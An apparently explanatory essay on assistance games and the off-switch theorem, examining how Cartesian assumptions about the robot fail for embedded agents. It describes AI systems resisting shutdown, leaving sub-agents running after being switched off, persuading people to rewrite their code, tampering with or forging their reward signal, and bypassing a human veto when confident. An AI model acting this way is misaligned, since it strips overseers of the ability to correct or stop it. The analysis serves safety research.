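# Cartesian Assumptions about the Robot in Assistance Games, and the Embedded-Agency Objections to Them

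## Assistance games and two pictures of an agent

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI system that helps a person without fully knowing what that person wants. It has two players, a human and a robot, where "robot" means any AI system, with or without a body. The players share a reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot has to work it out from what the human does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definition, and for some years the model was called CIRL, after the paper's title.

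Researchers have used assistance games to prove results about safety. The best known is that a robot unsure of its goal has an incentive to let a human switch it off. These proofs assume that the robot acts on the world from outside, knows the rules of the game, has a program that nothing can alter, and always takes the best available action. No AI system running on a physical computer fits that description exactly. A separate body of work on embedded agency studies what happens to theories of rational action when the agent is part of the world it acts on. How much of the safety case still holds for such an agent depends on how the proofs use each assumption, so the details of the definition matter.

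### Why leave the robot unsure of its goal

Most AI research has followed what Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine finds behaviour that scores well on it. This causes trouble when people write down the wrong objective. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, opens with a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we want. The paper also gives the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over.

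The owner of such a vacuum cleaner can unplug it. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, argued that this remedy fails as machines become more capable. A capable machine with a fixed objective pursues it however wrong the objective is. Being switched off would stop the machine from achieving its objective, so its best plan includes preventing shutdown, and may also include acquiring resources and deceiving people about what it is doing. None of this requires malice or consciousness. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gave two reasons to expect a wrong objective to do more damage as capability grows: people give more capable systems more consequential jobs, and those systems are better at exploiting the gap between the written objective and the intended one.

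Russell's alternative rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It does not initially know what those preferences are. Its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behaviour.

The robot's uncertainty about its objective matters most here, because it lets the robot treat a person shouting at it to stop as evidence that it is doing something the person doesn't want. A robot that is certain of its objective has nothing to learn from the shouting. The uncertainty makes a real difference only when more evidence can arrive. If none can, a robot unsure between several rewards can average them, weighted by probability, and maximise the average, which is a fixed objective, as Russell (2022) grants in *If We Succeed*. If more evidence can arrive, averaging ignores the value of getting it.

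Inverse reinforcement learning was already used to infer rewards from behaviour, but "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) identifies two problems with it. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the inferred reward as its own will end up wanting coffee. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal the human's reward, so that it wants the human to have coffee. The harder problem is that the technique assumes the human acts as though nobody were watching. Someone who knows that a robot is learning will explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is, which teaches the robot well but is an inefficient way to make coffee. A model that accounts for this behaviour needs two players, each acting with the other in mind.

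### The definition

Formally, an assistance game is a Markov game with identical payoffs. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state of the world and the players' present actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the game as a list of its ingredients:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

The table defines each symbol and shows what it stands for in the paper's small example. In that example, the human wants some mix of paperclips and staples, makes a couple of items, and then leaves the robot to make many more.

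| Symbol | Meaning | In the paperclip game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $S$ | The set of possible world states $s$ | The human's stock of paperclips and staples, and the round number |
| $A^H$ | The actions open to the human | Make 2 paperclips, 2 staples, or 1 of each |
| $A^R$ | The actions open to the robot | Make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each |
| $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ | The transition function: the probability of each next state $s'$, given the present state and both actions | The new items join the stock |
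| $\Theta$ | The set of possible reward parameters $\theta$; the human observes the true one, the robot does not | A number from 0 to 1, the worth of a paperclip; a staple is worth $1-\theta$ |
| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | The reward function, which gives both players the same number | $\theta$ times the paperclips made, plus $1-\theta$ times the staples made |
| $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | The prior: the probability of each starting state together with each $\theta$ | Every $\theta$ is equally likely |
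| $\gamma$ | The discount factor, from 0 to 1: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its size | 1, so both rounds count in full |

Play begins with a chance draw of the starting state and $\theta$ from $P_0$. The human observes $\theta$. Then, at each time step, both players observe the current state and choose their actions, both receive the reward, and each sees what the other did. The transition function produces the next state and the process repeats. (The paperclip game fits turn-taking into this scheme by ignoring the robot's action in the first round and the human's in the second.)

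Each player has a policy, a rule that turns everything the player has observed so far into the next action:

$$\pi^H : [A^H \times A^R \times S]^* \times \Theta \to A^H \qquad\qquad \pi^R : [A^H \times A^R \times S]^* \to A^R$$

The bracket with the star stands for a history of any length, made up of human actions, robot actions and states. Both rules take this history as input, and the human's rule also takes $\theta$. The history doesn't include rewards, so the robot earns reward without observing it and can't infer $\theta$ from it.

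A pair of policies has a value, the total discounted reward to expect when the two play together:

$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the draw from $P_0$ and over any randomness in the transitions. An optimal policy pair maximizes $J$ over both policies jointly.

Suppose first that the robot in the paperclip game ignores the human and maximizes the averaged objective from the previous section. On average over the prior, a paperclip and a staple are each worth one half, so making 90 of either yields 45 and making 50 of each yields 50. The robot therefore makes 50 of each. Now suppose the robot first watches the human make whichever item is worth more. If the human makes two staples, $\theta$ must be below one half, so a staple is worth three quarters on average, and making 90 staples yields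 67.5. Seeing this one small action raises the robot's expected contribution by more than a third.

The human can do slightly better by taking the robot's response into account. At $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human working alone would make staples. But the robot would respond with 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. In the optimal pair, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), and the robot responds by making 50 of each. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, this raises the total reward only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3. For Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the interesting result is that the teaching and the learning both came out of maximising a shared reward, without anyone programming them.

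*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) still uses the same tuple a decade later, except that the human moves first at each step and the robot sees the move before responding. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a Minecraft building task with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues also propose it as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. They object that a system rewarded for approval can do well by fooling the people who approve, a concern Wiener would have recognised.

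### Alexei and Emmy

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed the idea of embedded agency separately. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains it with two characters.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes in button presses and puts out pixels. He is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he can be unsure only about which one it is. Because he is outside the game, nothing in it can change him, and he never has to think about himself.

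The mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI assigns some probability to every environment a computer program could generate, and more to those generated by shorter programs, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. It considers only computable worlds but is not itself computable, so no world it considers could contain it. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic, and others call them Cartesian, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, meaning that its actions adapt to what it perceives but nothing in the environment can overwrite its fixed policy.

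Emmy is inside the world she is trying to influence. She differs from Alexei in four ways:

- She has no well-defined channels for input and output.
- She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate model of it.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself.
- She consists of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these as separate. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts. A world much larger than Emmy may also contain copies of her, and then it is unclear which events count as her output.

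They derive four problem areas from the four differences. Decision theory, in their usage, is the problem of what it means for Emmy to choose. Alexei can compare the results of feeding different inputs into a function. Emmy has no such function. Her choice is a fact about the world she is in, and if she can predict it, it is hard to say what "would have happened" had she chosen otherwise. Embedded world-models is the problem of learning when the truth is too big to be among one's hypotheses. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of possible worlds and rules them out one by one, and many of its guarantees assume that the real world is on the list, an assumption called realizability.

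Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds, or becomes, a more intelligent successor and wants that successor to keep its goals. The successor has to learn what the weaker, inconsistent original wanted, and should accept correction from it. Subsystem alignment, the last area, concerns problems that arise inside the agent. An agent that searches a rich enough space of possible solutions may find one that is itself an optimiser, with its own goals and a reason to appear helpful.

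Demski and Garrabrant place learning someone else's goals among the open problems of robust delegation. An assistance game is a precise proposal for how to do this, but the learner in it is a Cartesian agent, like Alexei.

Formal models of Emmy exist. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines an agent as an automaton inside the state space of its own environment, run by the environment's dynamics, and shows that the size of its internal state limits the behaviour it can produce. An older model by Orseau and Ring goes further and treats the agent as only a stretch of bits on the tape of the computer that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. People still use Cartesian models for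 roughly this reason, since it is much easier to prove things about Alexei.

### Four assumptions about the robot

The fact that assistance games idealise the robot is not by itself an objection to them. Russell compares proofs about AI to structural engineering, where an analysis may begin by assuming that a beam is perfectly rigid. Real beams bend, but the result still applies if the calculated forces would bend a real beam only slightly. But if the beam is under heavy compression, a slight bend produces sideways forces that bend it further, and it collapses. Each assumption therefore has to be checked separately to see whether a small departure from it has only small effects. Four of the assumptions follow directly from the definition of an assistance game.

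In an assistance game, a boundary separates the robot from its environment. The robot can affect things only through its action $a^R$, which appears only in the transition and reward functions. At every step it observes the state and the human's action without error, so no sensor can break and the robot cannot make one human action look like another. It also cannot change $\theta$, which stays constant. There is no reward signal for the robot to seize, so wireheading, in which an agent takes over the source of its own reward, cannot occur in the game.

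Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) loosen this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. Their players get observations that may reveal only part of the state, and the robot's actions can affect what the human sees. They prove that even a robot in an optimal policy pair must sometimes obstruct the human's view to pass on something more important. But the rule that generates the observations is another fixed part of the tuple, and the robot's policy is still a function from past observations and actions to the next action.

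The rules, too, are fixed, and both players know them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state explicitly that both players know the prior, and computing an optimal pair of policies presupposes that the rest of the tuple is known as well. The robot is therefore ignorant only of $\theta$. The true $\theta$ is drawn from the same distribution that the robot starts with as its belief, so the robot's prior is correct by construction and realizability holds. Emmy has no such guarantee, because she is too small to hold a true model of her world. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the human's preference change from round to round, but nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins. The paper also proves that there are fundamental limits to learning if later preferences may depend on earlier play.

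"Knowing the rules" requires more than knowing the tuple. To learn anything from an action, the robot also needs to know which policy produced it. If the human makes two staples, $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1/2 if the human is maximizing immediate reward, between 0 and 41/92 if the human is following the optimal policy pair, and between 0 and 1/3 under another policy that the 2016 paper uses as an illustration. The robot observes the same action perfectly in all three cases, but should draw a different conclusion in each. The optimal pair avoids this difficulty because it represents what the players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human observed $\theta$. The 2016 paper describes programming both players to follow a set policy as clearly infeasible in reality, and leaves the coordination problem to future work.

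A third assumption, easily missed, is that the robot's policy is not part of the state. The transition function takes a state and two actions and returns another state, and no state contains a copy of $\pi^R$ that an action could change. The robot learns during play in the sense that its behaviour depends on what it has seen, but before the first move $\pi^R$ already specifies its response to every possible history. Nobody can patch or retrain the robot halfway through, and the robot cannot rewrite itself. Its memory cannot be altered either, because the policy takes the complete history as input, however long, and that history is not stored anywhere in the world. A modeller can add an off switch to the game, but only as a move with stipulated consequences. Wyeth and Hutter single out the same assumption in AIXI. Russell wrote that a program that cannot overwrite its own code digitally might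 still learn to persuade people to perform "brain surgery" on it, and he warned against rescuing a failed safety proof by simply assuming that the code stays fixed.

Finally, the solution is an exact maximum, the best of all possible policy pairs. The definition leaves out how the robot arrives at its policy, so thinking takes no time and contains no mistakes. In practice the maximum usually can't be found, although the 2016 paper reduces the problem to a simpler one. For the repeated version of the game, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that even getting closer than a factor of $1-1/e$, about 63 per cent, to the best joint policy is computationally intractable. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained the policy of their Minecraft robot by adjusting a neural network on sampled games. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this kind of optimisation under subsystem alignment, where one searches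 for something that works without fully understanding what one has found.

A policy that falls only slightly short of the optimal $J$ can still have a serious flaw. $J$ is an average over everything that might happen, so a situation that comes up once in a thousand games has little effect on it. In a one-step game with rewards from 0 to 1, a policy that gets no reward in that situation loses at most a thousandth in expected value. The human reaching for the off switch could well be such a situation.

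## What the off-switch theorem proves and what each step assumes

The off-switch game is an assistance game reduced to a single decision. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know whether the human would welcome it. It can go ahead, or it can give the human a chance to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proves that, under certain conditions, the robot never does better by denying the human that chance. The proof is only a few lines long, so it is easy to see where it relies on assumptions about the robot.

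### A hotel booking

On pages 197 to 199 of *Human Compatible*, Russell works through an example in which a robot assistant might book an expensive hotel for a woman called Harriet. The robot is unsure what the hotel, at its price, is worth to her. It thinks that every value between −40 and +60 is equally likely. It has three moves:

- It can book the hotel at once. The average of all the values from −40 to +60 is +10, so this is worth 10.
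- It can drop the matter, which in the game counts as switching itself off. This is worth 0.
- It can tell Harriet the plan and wait. Harriet knows her own mind, so she lets the robot go ahead if the value is positive and switches it off if the value is negative. There is a 60 per cent chance that she likes the hotel, and then it is worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

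The robot waits, which is worth 8 more than booking at once. The gain comes entirely from avoiding the bookings that Harriet would have disliked, which have a 40 per cent chance and an average value of −20. If the range ran from −60 to +40 instead, booking at once would be worth −10, switching itself off would be worth 0, and waiting would be worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the robot would still wait.

In the off-switch game, the robot chooses whether Harriet has a say. Hadfield-Menell explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that the aim was to measure a robot's incentive to accept oversight, which requires a model in which the robot could also avoid it.

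The robot gains by waiting only because Harriet's decision depends on what the hotel is worth to her. Suppose that lightning, rather than Harriet, switched the robot off 40 per cent of the time. Waiting would then be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 the robot would expect from booking at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the shutdown is random and unrelated to the value of the action, waiting never beats the better of the other two moves.

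### The general proof

Write $u$ for the value of the proposed action to the human, and $p(u)$ for the robot's probability density over $u$. The expected value of acting is an integral over all values of $u$, which we can split at zero:

$$E[\text{act}] = \int_{-\infty}^{0} u\,p(u)\,du + \int_{0}^{\infty} u\,p(u)\,du$$

If the robot waits, the human vetoes the action whenever $u$ is negative. The left-hand part therefore becomes zero and the right-hand part stays as it was:

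$$E[\text{wait}] = \int_{-\infty}^{0} 0\cdot p(u)\,du + \int_{0}^{\infty} u\,p(u)\,du$$

Subtracting gives

$$E[\text{wait}] - E[\text{act}] = -\int_{-\infty}^{0} u\,p(u)\,du \;\geq\; 0$$

because $u$ is negative everywhere in that integral. Russell gives this argument in a note on page 316. Call the difference $L$, the expected loss that the veto prevents. Waiting also beats switching off, by the right-hand integral, which we can call $G$. The robot's incentive to wait is its advantage over the next best move, so it equals the smaller of $L$ and $G$. It is positive whenever the robot gives some probability both to $u$ being positive and to $u$ being negative. In the hotel example $G$ is 18 and $L$ is 8.

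The comparison holds for each value of $u$, as well as on average. If the hotel is worth 25 to Harriet, waiting and booking both yield 25. If it is worth −25, waiting yields 0 and booking yields −25. So waiting is never worse than booking, whatever the robot believes about the hotel, though the belief determines whether the expected advantage is positive or zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to a well-known theorem on the value of information. In the version that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, an agent must choose an action $f$ and can first learn, at no cost, which of several events $E$ has occurred. Then

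$$\sum_{E} p(E)\,\max_{f} E[f \mid E] \;\geq\; \max_{f} E[f]$$

The left side is the value of learning $E$ before choosing an action, and the right side is the value of choosing now. An agent that learns $E$ can ignore it and do what it would have done anyway, which gives the right side, so choosing the best action given $E$ does at least as well. In the off-switch game, $E$ is Harriet's answer, which reveals whether $u$ is positive. A robot that heard her answer and then made its own choice would book after a yes and stop after a no, which is the same outcome as deferring to her.

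### Weakening the assumptions one at a time

On page 186, Russell describes how an engineer first analyses a perfectly rigid beam, then repeats the analysis for a flexible beam with some stiffness $K$, and keeps removing unrealistic assumptions until the rest seem true enough. The off-switch theorem is simple enough to treat the same way, and the hotel example shows whether a small departure from each assumption changes the result only slightly.

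The game assumes that the off switch always works. Suppose instead that it fails with probability $q$, and that when it fails, the robot books the hotel against Harriet's wishes. Waiting is then worth $18 - 8q$, which exceeds 10 unless the switch never works. A slightly unreliable switch lowers the value of waiting slightly and leaves the robot's choice unchanged.

The game also assumes that nothing further happens once the robot is switched off. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal by Russell and Patrick LaVictoire of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an automated scientist that runs on several computers. It shuts down when told to, but leaves behind sub-agents that keep running the laboratories. No value of $q$ captures this failure, because the switch worked.

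The theorem also assumes that the robot cannot influence Harriet's answer. Suppose the way it presents hotels leads her to approve anything worth more than $-c$. Waiting is then worth $18 - c^2/200$, which is 16 at $c = 20$. At $c = 40$ she approves everything, and waiting is worth 10, the same as booking without asking. For any $c$ up to 40, the robot has no reason to book without asking. The theorem's conclusion therefore stays true even as Harriet's veto gradually loses its effect, because the theorem is about the robot's choice of move and doesn't guarantee that the human keeps control.

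The robot has no reason to seek this influence, because it lowers the expected reward. But this assumes that the hotel's value to Harriet is fixed. If the robot could make her fond of a bad hotel, it would gain by doing so. Neth (2025) raises this possibility in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* and sets it aside.

The list of moves is harder to test, since a move is either available or not. The proof compares asking Harriet and waiting for her decision with two alternatives, and any fourth move worth more than 18 would be better than asking. A robot that could learn from Harriet's old hotel reviews whether she would like this one would make the right decision every time without giving her a veto. Reading the reviews would then be worth exactly 18, which is better than asking if asking lowers the payoff at all. Russell allows for such a loss on page 199 and accepts that it makes the robot ask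 less often. In the three-move game, the robot asks as long as the loss is below 8.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty as a move by Nature, which draws the value of the action from a distribution that both players know. This makes the robot's belief correct by definition. An incorrect belief about the hotel would do little harm, though, because waiting is never worse for any value of $u$. The exception is a robot certain that Harriet will like the hotel. It expects no gain from her veto and is indifferent between booking and waiting, so even a tiny penalty for asking would make it book. The robot does, however, have to be right that a yes from Harriet means the hotel is good.

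Finally, the proof establishes an inequality between expected values. To conclude that the robot waits, we must also assume that it works out these values and acts on them. In the hotel example, it can misjudge the difference by almost 8 and still wait. But if its belief runs from −10 to +90, booking is worth 40 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so an error of little more than one per cent in either figure could reverse the choice. Training could easily produce a policy with an error of that size.

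### Neth's objection

Neth, a philosopher, argues that the theorem needs strong premises about the robot, which real AI systems might not satisfy. The robot must maximise expected utility, be certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalization (the standard Bayesian rule for revising probabilities given new evidence), and have perfect access to what the human wants. Neth concludes that without these premises, we have no guarantee that the robot will defer.

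Good's theorem uses two of the premises, that the robot maximises expected utility and that it is certain it will update correctly. Some theories of rational choice instead let an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and agents that follow them sometimes prefer not to learn because the evidence might mislead them. An expected-utility maximiser can also have reason to refuse free information if it thinks it might fail to update correctly. Neth expects advanced robots to have that doubt about themselves. They are physical systems embedded in the world, so many things can go wrong with the mechanism that revises their beliefs, and a sufficiently advanced robot would realise this. Exact conditionalization is also computationally intractable in general.

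Good's theorem fails for such agents, but the original off-switch theorem survives. In the original game, the robot neither updates its beliefs nor makes a choice after Harriet answers. Her decision takes effect automatically, and waiting is at least as good as booking, whatever the hotel is worth. Even a robot that tries to avoid the worst case therefore has no reason to reject waiting. Neth grants much of this in a footnote, noting that aversion to information matters only if the robot makes the final decision after hearing the answer.

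But that version of the game is arguably the realistic one for an embedded robot. After a physical robot hears "no", it still has to stop, and the computation that stops it is part of the robot. The payoff table omits this step by setting the payoff of a veto to 0 in every case. Neth's argument about information is therefore strongest against the assumption that the robot can commit in advance to obeying the answer.

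The premise of perfect access is more vulnerable. The robot might mishear Harriet, or she might be lying, perhaps even to herself. Neth takes the confident robot, whose belief runs from −10 to +90, and supposes that her answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, whether or not she would like the hotel. Waiting is then worth

$$0.9 \times 45\,(1-\varepsilon) - 0.1 \times 5\,\varepsilon = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

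Booking is worth 40, so the robot books without asking once the error rate $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2 per cent. It would still be willing to listen to Harriet if it could then decide for itself, but at an error rate of 2 per cent it would book the hotel whatever she answered.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that human error can remove the incentive to defer, and they regard this as correct behaviour in some cases. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Hadfield-Menell gives an exact formula in the thesis for a robot whose belief is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the human allows an action of value $u$ with probability $\pi(u)$, the robot's incentive to wait is

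$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(u)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's answer responds to $u$. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. Neth's addition is that no error rate above zero is low enough to guarantee deference, because a sufficiently confident robot will always bypass the human.

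How worrying this is depends on how often Harriet errs, how much is at stake, and which decisions she gets wrong. With errors of Neth's kind, the robot waits as long as $\varepsilon$ is below $\min(G, L)/(G + L)$. This limit is 0.5/41, or 1.2 per cent, for Neth's robot and 8/26, or about 31 per cent, for Russell's original robot. Suppose instead that Harriet errs only when she is nearly indifferent, choosing wrongly whenever the hotel is worth between −1 and +1. She is still wrong 2 per cent of the time, but her errors lower the expected payoff by only 0.01, so even the confident robot waits. The noisy human that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model errs mostly in cases like these, but the errors caused by a bad microphone aren't concentrated there.

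If the robot's belief about the hotel is accurate, bypassing Harriet does her no harm on average. The danger comes from combining unreliable answers with an inaccurate belief. Suppose that Harriet's answers are wrong 2 per cent of the time, and that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster worth −10,000, which the robot's belief leaves out. The robot values booking at 40 and waiting at 39.7, so it books. Once the disaster is included, booking is worth about 30 and waiting about 39.4. Either fault alone would have been harmless, because the robot would have waited if Harriet's answers had been perfect or its own belief had been accurate.

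Neth's main conclusion is sound. The off-switch game was supposed to spare people from writing down the right reward function, but Neth points out that the right prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard to write down. Neth is less convincing on how often robots would fail to defer. Misleading answers are common, but the 1.2 per cent figure comes from an example in which the worst outcome is only −10. A robot that gave weight to severe outcomes would have a larger $L$, and would either defer at much higher error rates or switch itself off. Neth also cites work by Ryan Carey and by Smitha Milli and colleagues in which deference fails because the robot's model is wrong in other ways.

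### Departures that are not small

The theorem only partly passes Russell's test. The expected value of waiting changes smoothly as the switch, the presentation or the answers get worse. But the guarantee that the robot will always defer fails at any error rate above zero, because the robot could hold a belief under which that rate is too high for deferring to be the better choice.

Some failures come from what a model leaves out, rather than from a small departure from its assumptions. Russell gives an example from computer security (p. 187). Mathematicians have proved certain encryption protocols secure, yet attackers have recovered passwords by listening to a keyboard or measuring the voltage on a power line. These attacks exploit physical effects that the proofs omit because they treat the computer as a purely digital process. Adding a little noise to the digital model would not have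 revealed these attacks. Defenders had to change the design, for instance by writing code that produces the same voltage fluctuations whatever the message.

Russell makes the same point on page 189, where he warns against assuming that an AI program's code stays fixed. He recommends changing the design so that the system has no incentive to modify critical parts of its own code. The off-switch game cannot show whether a robot has such an incentive, because none of the robot's three moves alters its program.

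The off-switch theorem includes no machine components or learning algorithms, unlike the theorem Russell would eventually like to prove, which he sketches on page 187. That theorem would start from a machine made of specified components, each with its own learning algorithm, connected to one another and to the environment in specified ways. It would conclude that the machine's behaviour is very probably close to the best that any machine with the same computational and physical capabilities could achieve, and it would have to hold however intelligent the components became. Russell calls provably beneficial AI an aspiration rather than a promise, and notes that engineers have far less experience with assumptions about AI than with assumptions about beams.

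### What the model is for

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the off-switch game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract model that stands in for many more complicated situations. They leave several complications for future work, including a cost for disabling the switch, more moves for the robot and a second human. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games "first and foremost" a tool of analysis, which lets researchers state assumptions about alignment precisely and see what follows, rather than a blueprint. He did not think that building today's systems as solutions to assistance games would meaningfully reduce existential risk, because current methods cannot track uncertainty about goals well enough. He also suspected that it is a mistake to build systems that become fully rational in the limit.

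Hadfield-Menell recalled that around 2015 many AI researchers did not accept that giving a machine a task also gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. The game in the off-switch paper was meant to show them this as simply as possible.

This is a good defence against the complaint that the game is unrealistic. Read as analysis, the theorem identifies two things that give a robot a reason to defer: uncertainty about what the human wants, and human decisions that carry information about it. Neth's calculations support that reading by showing what happens when either one weakens. But a tool of analysis offers no assurance about any actual machine. Neth describes a dilemma in which strong assumptions allow interesting proofs that may not apply to real systems, while weak assumptions apply widely but prove little. The game's proposers have also sometimes presented it as more than a tool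 of analysis. "The Off-Switch Game" concludes that uncertainty about objectives leads to safer designs, and on page 200 Russell is confident that the link between uncertainty and deference will survive further complications.

Russell had helped to plan work on the missing part. His proposal with LaVictoire sought $200,000 over two years to study corrigible agents, which have no incentive to manipulate, resist or deceive their operators. MIRI's document describes the usual separation of agent and environment as very restrictive for studying such agents. It proposes models in which the environment includes the AI system, its hardware, its operators and its reward channel, and it sets a target of summer 2016 for a minimal framework that could represent the shutdown problem. It also contains the idea behind the off-switch game, that a robot that wants to maximise human utility but is unsure what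 that is should treat the press of a shutdown button as evidence that it has the utility function wrong. The November 2016 paper developed that idea into a theorem but still modelled the robot as outside its environment.

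## The boundary between the robot and the world

A robot in an assistance game interacts with its world only through its actions and observations. A physical robot also interacts with its world in other ways. Its processor draws power and gives off heat, its memory sits on a disk that other programs can read, and people who have studied its code can predict its choices and act on those predictions before it chooses. The robot has these effects without choosing them as actions. The world can also affect the robot without producing an observation. A power cut can stop a calculation halfway, an engineer can edit a file, and a failing chip can change a number in memory. The robot can't weigh such an event as evidence, because the event alters the process the robot uses to weigh evidence.

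Most of these contacts don't affect a hotel booking. A contact threatens a safety proof only if it can change the robot's program, the evidence the robot receives about the human, or the quantity the robot maximises.

### Persuasion as a side channel

The attack through the power line is an example of what security researchers call a side-channel attack, and on page 188 Russell describes an equivalent for AI. A proof that a program is correct begins with a description of the program. In AI, that description usually separates the agent, which decides, from the environment it acts on. Since people design the agent, they can reasonably assume it has the structure they gave it. A cautious designer might also prove that the agent's learning process can change its code only in a few harmless ways. But the agent could still learn to persuade people to change the code for it.

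The robot in this story can influence people by talking to them, an ordinary action that the game includes in $a^R$, so it needs no hidden output channel. But the game can't represent a person rewriting the robot's policy, because no state contains that policy. Someone who monitored the robot for forbidden outputs would see only conversation. The proof about the learning process would also remain correct, because an engineer, rather than the learning process, changed the code.

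The robot's influence on people through conversation is harder to fix than a leaky power line, because a robot that could never influence people by talking to them wouldn't be much use as an assistant.

### Wireheading

The boundary also protects the robot's goal. Russell recounts experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their brains' reward systems. They kept pressing it, without stopping to eat or drink, until they collapsed. Wireheading, an agent's takeover of its own reward, is named after experiments like these.

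Russell explains why AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, could not do this. Its world is the 361 points of a Go board, its only actions are to place stones, and its reward of +1 for a win comes from outside that world, as with Alexei and his video game. A much more capable version might notice that the board leaves a lot unexplained, such as where the opponent's moves come from and what carries out its own calculations. It could try patterns of stones until somebody responded, and eventually persuade that person to set its reward to +1 permanently. In this thought experiment, the original AlphaGo was protected because it had no model of the physical world, even though the machine running it was always part of that world.

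Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work through a smaller case on a grid. An agent should push diamonds into a goal area and keep rocks out of it. Its reward is the number of diamonds there times one parameter, plus the number of rocks times another. The two parameters sit on tiles in the grid, and stepping on a tile flips its parameter between −1 and +1. At the start they wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds, but a visit to the user's tile corrects them. What the best policy does depends on how the agent uses the reward:

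- An ordinary reinforcement learner, which maximises the reward it observes, sets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- An agent that judges the future by its present reward function gains nothing by changing the parameters. But it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks, because after a correction it would stop. (A variant that ignores how a correction would change its later behaviour does not avoid the user.)
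- An agent that treats the user's correction as evidence of what the user wants goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues call the last design direct learning, and give the assistance game as an example. This design avoids the tampering and the resistance to correction, provided the agent knows it can trust the user's correction.

### Why seizing the signal should not pay

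Russell starts his argument for this design (p. 208) by distinguishing reward signals from actual rewards. Standard reinforcement learning treats them as the same thing. In an assistance game, the human's preferences determine the actual reward, and the signal only provides information about it. A robot that takes control of the signal therefore gains no reward and loses a source of information about how to get it.

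The hotel example from *Human Compatible* shows the size of the loss. Suppose the robot can forge Harriet's answer so that it always reads "yes". A reinforcement learner that earns one point for every yes expects 0.6 points if it asks honestly and 1 point if it forges the answer, so it forges. The robot in the assistance game expects 18 from an honest answer but only 10 from a forged one, because a forged yes would lead it to book every hotel, good or bad. Forging would lose it 8, the same amount it gained by asking.

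Everitt and colleagues turn this into a general claim about direct learning. They assume that the data people provide doesn't itself change the world, carries no information about how the world works, and doesn't enter the reward. The data can then affect reward only by guiding the agent's later actions, so the agent's only possible reason to influence the data is to make it more informative about what the user wants. This incentive can still lead to harm, since an agent might interrogate someone against their will to get the information.

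Assistance games don't quite meet these conditions, because Harriet's action changes the state and enters the reward function. The robot can therefore have reasons other than learning to influence her behaviour, for example by handing her a tool. This influence is harmless as long as the robot is maximising the right reward.

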